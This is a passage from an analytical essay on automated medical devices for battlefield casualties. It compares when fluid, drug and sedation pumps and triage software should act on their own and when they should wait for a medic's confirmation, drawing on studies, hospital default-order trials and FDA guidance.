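Resuscitation can cause fluid overload, in which fluid leaves the blood vessels and collects in the tissues and lungs. *Crystalloid infusion rate during fluid resuscitation from acute haemorrhage*, a modelling study, estimates that holding blood volume steady can leave 2.5 to 3.8 litres of extra fluid in the tissues, and warns against continuing crystalloid for more than two hours. A cap on total volume would contain this even if every sensor were wrong. A rule like ReFit's would also contain it, by withholding fluid when the casualty is unlikely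 to respond. Away from a ventilator, the pump could use a cruder test and not repeat a bolus that failed to raise blood pressure.

That test conflicts with ARC's bleeding rule. A casualty whose pressure does not rise may be bleeding heavily or may already be full of fluid, and the controller can't tell which from pressure alone. This is a good point for it to hand the decision to a medic, who can look for blood.

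When a sensor signal is lost, ReFit holds norepinephrine at its current rate and gives no new fluid, whereas CRUISE starts giving both fluid and vasopressor. Each choice makes sense for its sensor. ReFit reads pressure through a tube in an artery, so a lost signal probably means a loose cable. CRUISE uses sensors outside the body, which often fail because the pressure has fallen too low to detect. CRUISE's backup algorithm started in every pig, on average about nine minutes after the injury.

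A sensor can still slip off a casualty whose pressure is normal, and CRUISE's default would then treat someone who needed no treatment. Giving a single small bolus and then requiring a second reading would limit the harm. An immediate alarm and a time limit on the old rate would do the same for ReFit's default. That time limit should be well below the ten minutes that the loose cable went unnoticed.

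A blood pressure sensor that reads too low is worse than one that fails completely, because the controller keeps acting on the wrong reading. If the sensor reads 20 mmHg low, a pump aiming for 65 mmHg will raise the true pressure to 85. Regular checks against a second device, such as an arm cuff, would catch the error, and the cap on total volume would limit over-infusion until then.

ARC's pigs needed 52 millilitres of crystalloid a minute, a rate that empties a half-litre bag in less than ten minutes. Once the bag is empty, blood pressure stops rising, and a rule like ARC's would treat this as bleeding and speed up the pump. The pump should track the bag by weight or by volume delivered, warn the medic several minutes before it runs out, and stop before air reaches the line. It should treat a poor response as bleeding only after confirming that fluid is flowing.

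Even a pump that acts on its own needs someone to change the fluid bag, so it can't work unattended for longer than its supply lasts. The low-supply warning should come earlier for norepinephrine than for fluids, because the casualty's blood pressure may collapse when the syringe is empty.

### Treatments ranked by how far they can be undone

A wrong action matters less if a medic can reverse it on returning, which is also why the stopping rule has a shorter wait for reversible actions. The common treatments differ a good deal in how reversible they are.

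| Treatment | What happens when it stops | What remains | Could it run without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | The effect fades within minutes | Little, apart from a emptier cylinder | Yes |
| Small fluid bolus | The fluid stays in the body | Some dilution of the blood | Yes, under a cap on the total |
| Vasopressor | The effect fades within minutes, and pressure may drop sharply | Any harm from poor blood flow | Adjusting it, yes; starting it, only with advance permission |
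| Blood | The blood stays in the body | One unit fewer for others, and possible reactions | Only with advance permission |
| Sedation | The drug takes time to wear off | Any harm from stopped breathing | Reducing it, usually; starting or increasing it, no |

A 250 millilitre fluid bolus ranks above a vasopressor as a candidate for the act-unless-vetoed default, even though the drug clears quickly and the fluid cannot be taken back out. A mistaken bolus of that size will seldom do lasting harm to an adult, although it can matter if a clot is fragile. A vasopressor can hide continuing blood loss behind a normal reading, and as Lopez and colleagues point out, the heart's output may fall even as the pressure looks acceptable. A medic who returns to a casualty and sees a pressure of 65 mmHg may move on to someone else when this one is nearly out of blood. Once the infusion has started, however,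 making a medic approve each small change would be dangerous and impractical.

Choosing a default is hardest for blood. It is scarce, and a unit from an incompatible donor can kill. OpenAnesthesia's *management of perioperative coagulopathies* reports that the citrate in stored blood rapidly uses up calcium, which weakens the heart and clotting. ReFit gives calcium after the first unit to counter this. These are reasons to require a person's decision, but the benefit of blood probably depends on giving it early, so a long wait for that decision could do more harm than with any other treatment in the table.

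The solution is for the pump to prompt the medic for advance permission when the medic connects the unit. A medic who has just checked and hung a unit has already made most of the judgement that confirmation is supposed to add. A second unit would need new permission.

Sedation should stay under recommend-and-wait even if the medic is often slow to respond. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* notes that anaesthesia that is too deep can depress the circulation. This is especially dangerous for a bleeding casualty. Closed-loop anaesthesia works in operating theatres, but *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026) says that an anaesthetist must supervise the algorithms, even if one anaesthetist could watch several operations from a control room. Theatre patients also usually have a secured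 airway and staff within reach. A ventilated casualty in an evacuation helicopter is closer to those conditions, so small automatic increases in sedation within a range set by the medic might be acceptable there.

### Several controllers on one casualty

Developers usually design and test one treatment at a time. The controller in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Modeling and Stochastic Radial Basis Function Predictive Control* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about how each patient will respond, but it gives only crystalloid. A badly wounded casualty may have a fluid pump, a sedation pump and a ventilator, and each changes the measurements that the others rely on.

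The Army's supervisory algorithm decides when each device runs. Snider and colleagues connected ARC to a self-tightening tourniquet on a bench model with a silicone arm. The supervisor tightens the tourniquet first and starts the fluid only when the arm has stopped bleeding, so that fluid isn't lost through an open wound. It then checks every 15 seconds for a loose tourniquet or a pressure below 85 mmHg, and restarts whichever device the casualty needs. It handled all five test scenarios, including one in which the tourniquet slipped during an internal bleed.

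The two devices were easy to coordinate because stopping a bleed and replacing the lost fluid serve the same purpose. The supervisor also assumed from the start that the casualty had a bleeding limb. Snider and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for devices with conflicting aims are still unclear.

Fluid and sedation conflict because the sedative propofol widens the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure, while fluid dilutes the propofol and makes the sedation lighter. In *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices*, Jafari Ozoumchelooei (2026) simulated patients with uncoordinated controllers for blood pressure and propofol, each in a fast and a slow version. The table gives the share of simulations that broke at least one safety limit.

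| Fluid controller | Sedation controller | Pressure fell too low | Sedation became too light | Any limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2% | 0% | 18% |
| Fast | Slow | 0% | 23% | 40% |
| Slow | Fast | 59% | 0% | 66% |
| Slow | Slow | 19% | 0% | 34% |

When run together, the controllers also used more of every treatment than when each ran alone, with a median increase of at least 20% in fluid and 75% in propofol. For 14% of the simulated patients, no steady combination of doses could reach both targets safely, so tuning the controllers better would not have helped them.

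Conservative tuning may work best for a controller used alone, as in the vasopressor tests, but in the simulation the worst of the four pairs combined a slow fluid pump with a fast sedation pump. The simulation is not clinical evidence, and its controllers were not intended for sale. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a buyer who chooses each pump by its separate test results could end up with that pair.

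Mixed defaults could have the same effect. A fluid pump that waits for confirmation responds very slowly when the medic is busy. If the sedation pump beside it acts on its own, the sedative lowers blood pressure while the fluid that would correct it still needs confirmation. If fluid instead runs automatically and increases in sedation need confirmation, the risk is lighter sedation, which can mean pain and distress but is usually less dangerous than a further fall in pressure.

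A veto can cause trouble in the same way. A medic who stops the fluid because the line has come out may not think of the sedation pump, which keeps lowering the patient's blood pressure. Stopping one pump should make the supervisor recheck the others. In this case, it should hold the sedation at or below its current rate and show the medic that it has.

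## Triage recommendations that take effect without confirmation

A triage recommender influences which casualties get medics, vehicles and blood. Casualties compete for these resources, much as two pumps on one casualty can work against each other because both affect the same blood pressure. The recommender is acting, not just advising, when its output takes effect before anyone has confirmed it.

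### What acting means for software that ranks

How serious that is depends on what the output sets in motion.

| What takes effect | What people then do | How to undo it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new category on a shared display | Medics and stretcher teams change the order of their visits | Correct the entry | A casualty has deteriorated while the team was elsewhere |
| An evacuation request | A dispatcher weighs it against other requests | Cancel it by radio | A helicopter has turned away from someone else |
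| A vehicle for one casualty | A crew drives to the casualty | Redirect the crew | The vehicle has left with the wrong person |
| A unit of blood for one casualty | Someone carries it over and hangs it | Give it to another casualty | The transfusion has started |

Each of these steps can have its own default. A new category could appear on the display immediately, labeled as unconfirmed, while the helicopter request waits for a medic to confirm it. If a vehicle leaves without confirmation, the drive serves as the veto window. If the drive takes eight minutes, the medic has eight minutes to redirect the crew, and the casualty loses no time waiting for a decision.

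If the device wrongly assigns a casualty a low category, no crew sets off for a medic to call back. The casualty waits, and the mistake becomes irreversible once they have lost too much blood, possibly with nobody watching.

When a resuscitation controller makes a mistake, it usually harms the casualty it is treating, and a medic who checks on that casualty may notice. A triage recommender's mistake can harm a different casualty. If the software overestimates how urgently one person needs evacuation, that person gets a helicopter place they hardly needed, and someone else loses it. The second person may have a working sensor and a correct category, so nothing on the screen suggests a problem. Resuscitation controllers create this risk only when they use a scarce supply, such as the unit's last bag of blood.

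### Three casualties and one place

Suppose a helicopter can take one casualty now and will come back for the others in an hour. The survival figures are invented.

| Casualty | Survival if evacuated now | Survival if evacuated in an hour | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bleeding in the abdomen | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B, chest wound | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| C, leg wound under a working tourniquet | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

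Casualty A should go first, but the medic put B at the top of the list ten minutes ago, before A got worse, and is now busy. The software proposes a new order. It puts A first if its data are good, but puts C first if C's blood pressure sensor has slipped and reads too low.

| What happens | Who goes first | Expected survivors out of three |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts and is right | A | 2.45 |
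| Nobody confirms, and the old order stands | B | 2.30 |
| The software acts and is wrong | C | 2.17 |
| Nobody confirms, and the helicopter leaves empty | Nobody | 2.15 |

A can lose 30 points under either default because of a problem that began elsewhere. Under recommend-and-wait, the medic may be busy with another patient, and under act-unless-vetoed, a sensor on C may be loose.

Acting on the software's recommendation is better than keeping the old order if the software is right more than about 46% of the time. Acting is always better than leaving the seat empty, even when the software picks C. Designers therefore need to know what will happen to the seat if nobody answers before they can compare the two defaults.

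Holding the helicopter for a medic's answer can also be worthwhile. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time, and a medic who answered would always choose correctly. The answer would then add 5.6 points of survival across the three casualties. If survival falls at a steady rate, each minute of waiting lowers their combined survival by about 0.8 points, since the return flight is delayed too. The helicopter could therefore wait about seven minutes before the loss equalled the gain.

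Software can already make this kind of comparison for fluids. *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties* (Jin, Frock and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that used ten minutes of vital signs to predict how simulated casualties would fare over the next hour with different shares of a limited supply, then selected the best allocation. Unlike a controller for a single patient, a device that applied such an allocation without asking would deliberately give some casualties less. Because the casualties were simulated, the study doesn't show how often the predictions would be wrong for real people.

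### What current systems assume

*The Army's haemorrhage index.* APPRAISE-HRI is an Android app from the same US Army institute. It reads heart rate and blood pressure from a monitor and gives a haemorrhage risk level of I (low), II (average) or III (high), updated every minute. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA cleared it in April 2024 to help military healthcare providers identify casualties who need immediate attention and evacuation, but it is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". USAMRDC's announcement, *APPRAISE-HRI, an artificial intelligence enabled decision-support application for military health care providers* (2024), also calls it decision support. The risk level appears without anyone's approval, but a person has to take any action that follows. The app is therefore recommend-and-wait, or strictly level 4 on Sheridan's scale, because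 it cannot carry out any action itself.

The Army tested the app on past records of 5,895 trauma patients, including civilians, about one in ten of whom had a haemorrhage. Level III was 6.88 times as common among patients with a haemorrhage as among the others, while level I was 0.18 times as common. The probability that a casualty at a given level is bleeding also depends on how common haemorrhage is among the casualties being assessed.

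| Level | Likelihood ratio | Chance of haemorrhage if 1 in 10 casualties has one | If 3 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.18 | 2% | 7% |
| II | 0.70 | 7% | 23% |
| III | 6.88 | 43% | 75% |

After an explosion, when more casualties are bleeding, a high level is more likely to be correct and a low level is less likely to be. This assumes that the ratios hold for soldiers with blast wounds, which the study did not test. Medics in the usability study found the app easy to use and interpreted its output correctly, but those results don't show what they would do with it while treating someone else.

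DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether software can make triage decisions as a particular expert would when there is no single right answer. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm. The programme's default is therefore closer to permission in advance than to a veto window.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical personnel. They first measured attributes such as how strongly each person favoured casualties from their own unit and how willing they were to leave a patient to search for others. They then showed participants decisions by software that matched their attributes to differing degrees. When participants had to delegate to one of two programs, they chose the matched one over an unmatched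 baseline 85% of the time.

The forced choice didn't let medics keep the decision, so that figure doesn't mean they would hand over 85% of their decisions. The match was weakly correlated with trust ratings (about 0.22), explaining around 5% of their variation. A close match is not always desirable, because software that copied a medic's preference for their own unit would apply it to every casualty, with nobody there to reconsider.

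McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up, for when the medic cannot answer, among the possible military uses. Such back-up matters most in mass-casualty triage, which DARPA's In the Moment programme has yet to take on. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) describes a second phase planned for that setting, but *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), from Kitware, one of the companies involved, describes the second phase as work on cybersecurity.

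Teams in the DARPA Triage Challenge send drones and robots to find and assess casualties in staged disasters. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout won the final in November 2026 and a prize of $1.5 million. The final simulated an outdoor market after a tornado, with 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings and cars. RoboScout used its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots. A year earlier, it came second with 630 points, behind a team called DART with 728.

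DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes a two-part final. One part scored the machines on finding casualties, making quick and detailed assessments, and measuring vital signs. The other scored how well they worked with medics. People still treat and move the casualties, so the format looks like recommend-and-wait.

In a programme summary, DARPA (2026) contrasts current practice, in which medics examine all casualties by hand, with a planned future in which they do so only for priority casualties. A casualty whom the software ranked low would then go without a hands-on examination unless a medic overrode the ranking, so the ranking would take effect without confirmation. The plan could save many lives by freeing medics for the worst injured, but it puts the software's least visible errors under an act-unless-vetoed default.

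Most other tools are further from use. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review, notes that most are still at the proof-of-concept stage and that their effects on patients are uncertain.

### Default orders in hospitals

No field trial has compared the two defaults for triage recommendations. The best evidence on how clinicians treat an order that stands unless they cancel it comes from hospital wards.

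*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at 11 US hospitals in patients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Each hospital began with usual care, in which clinicians could choose to order a palliative care consultation. The hospitals then switched, in random order, to a system that ordered one automatically unless the clinician opted out. The trial enrolled 34,239 patients, and the main analysis covered the 24,065 who stayed at least 72 hours.

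*Ordering Palliative Care Consult by Default Increases Rate of Consultation*, a news report on the trial, gives a consultation rate of 43.9% with the default order and 16.6% without it. Consultations also came earlier with the default, after an average of 3.4 days instead of 4.6. Clinicians cancelled the order for fewer than 10% of patients, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Shows That Default Palliative Care Consultations for Patients Increases Support*.

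So clinicians seldom overrode the default, whether or not the system had ordered a consultation, and for most patients the default determined whether one took place. The low cancellation rate doesn't show how many clinicians agreed with the order, just as a medic's silence doesn't show that the medic agrees.

Ordering palliative care consultations by default did not shorten hospital stays overall or change mortality, but more patients went on to hospice care and more had do-not-resuscitate orders at discharge. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* points out that fewer than half of the patients in the default group saw a specialist, perhaps because there were too few specialists. Among patients who got a consultation only because of the default, the median stay was 9.6% shorter.

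The gap between orders and consultations matters for triage. If the system generated an order for every patient, at least 90 in 100 orders stood, but only about 44 led to a consultation. The default added requests without adding specialists. Automatic evacuation requests won't add helicopters either, so when requests exceed the available places, a dispatcher has to rank the requests again.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller randomised trial that is closer to a triage recommender because an algorithm selected the patients, 562 people with advanced cancer. Default orders raised palliative care consultations from 8% to 44%, and 6% of patients received systemic cancer treatment near the end of life, compared with 16% under usual care. Clinicians had to justify opting out. That is reasonable in a clinic, but a medic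 who has to type a reason before stopping a wrong evacuation will often let it go ahead.

Medics would probably accept defaults at least as often as hospital doctors do, because they have less time to cancel them. But medics cannot tolerate mistakes as readily as hospitals can. An unnecessary consultation takes up some of a specialist's day, while an unnecessary evacuation can deprive another casualty of their only chance of reaching a surgeon.

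### Advice that nobody has time to review

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive tasks as failing this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

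The FDA's examples strongly suggest that triage software counts as a medical device. They include alarms for life-threatening conditions, algorithms that indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre, and software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. A program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain may escape enforcement, but the same program for acute back pain after trauma does not. The review of trauma tools describes a model that predicts the need for life-saving treatment up to 15 minutes ahead. That might give a medic time to confirm, but the FDA would be very unlikely to exempt the model on that basis.

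Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has never defined "time-critical". This matters less for triage recommenders than for other software because most of them analyse repeated measurements from a monitor. The FDA treats such measurements as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device regardless of how much time the user has.

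The guidance is nonbinding and doesn't specify which default manufacturers should choose, but it weakens a common argument for recommend-and-wait, that a person checks every recommendation. The FDA warns that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and more so in urgent situations, because they can't consider other information. A medic who presses "confirm" two seconds after an alert has authorised the category but has probably not reviewed it. Adding a confirm button therefore doesn't make the software merely advisory, and the manufacturer still has to show that the algorithm is good enough.

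Confirmation still has some value, because a medic may know at once that a casualty is dead or that the sensor is on the wrong person. The display can also make a quick review possible by showing something the medic can compare with the casualty, such as "Urgent: pressure 82 and falling for ten minutes", instead of only "Urgent: score 0.87". The FDA similarly recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

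### Raising and lowering priority

One proposal would set the default by triage category. An urgent category would take effect at once, and a category that withholds or postpones treatment would always require a person's confirmation.

The main argument for letting urgent categories, but not low ones, take effect without confirmation is that a wrong low category can go uncorrected for longer. A medic sent to a casualty wrongly marked urgent can correct the category, but a casualty wrongly marked low priority may not be seen until they visibly deteriorate. The APPRAISE figures suggest the size of each risk at a scene where three in ten casualties are bleeding. If medics went straight to everyone at level III, about one visit in four would be unnecessary. If they automatically postponed 20 casualties at level I, one or two of those would probably be bleeding.

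The review *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* reports that traditional field triage tools underrate 10% to 35% of severely injured patients. Underrating is more dangerous than overrating. Software that could only raise a patient's triage category would catch some of the underrated patients and could not directly add to their number.

It could add to their number indirectly, however, because priority is relative. In the example with one helicopter place, the slipped sensor raised C's category and left A's unchanged, but A still lost the place. When there is only one place, moving one casualty up also moves another down, and a rule based only on category labels does not cover the move down.

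The rule also fills the urgent category over time. Suppose there are 20 casualties, 4 of them urgent, and each minute the software has a 1% chance of wrongly raising each of the other 16. If a busy medic lowers no one, about 7 of the 16 will be marked urgent after an hour, alongside the 4 who should be. (The 1% is invented, and real errors would cluster on the casualties with poor sensors.) Medics would then have to triage the urgent list by eye, or the software would have to rank people within it, which in effect lowers some of them.

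Letting the software reverse its own mistakes would prevent much of this. If it raised a casualty's category because of one low reading and the next five readings are normal, it could return the casualty to the last category a person set, but never below it. A casualty whom no person has assessed would stay urgent until somebody looked. Lowering a category automatically carries some risk, but this would only cancel a change that no person made or approved.

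The proposal is strongest when an urgent category only calls for a medic's attention. Finding a hidden haemorrhage is worth a few minutes of a medic's time, provided that false alarms stay rare enough for medics to keep responding. The proposal is much weaker when the category also assigns the last seat or the last unit of blood. In those cases the software should ask a person to decide, whether the category was raised or lowered, and show who would lose out, for example "C first; A waits an hour". If the helicopter has to leave before anyone replies, the seat should still go to someone. The last priority order that a medic confirmed is a sensible choice unless the software has proved accurate enough to do better, which required only 46% accuracy in the example.

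The hardest category is expectant, which medics use for casualties who will probably die whatever anyone does with the supplies at hand. Requiring a medic to make this decision can delay it, and in the meantime blood and attention may go to someone they cannot save while another casualty bleeds. But acting automatically on a prediction of death is dangerous. Once treatment stops, the casualty is likely to die whether or not the prediction was right, and the death will seem to confirm it. An expectant recommendation should therefore never take effect just because a time limit has passed. Until the medic responds, the software can lower the casualty's priority for the next unit of blood only under a rule that a person has set beforehand. It should also keep measuring the casualty's condition, since improvement is the one sign that the prediction was wrong.
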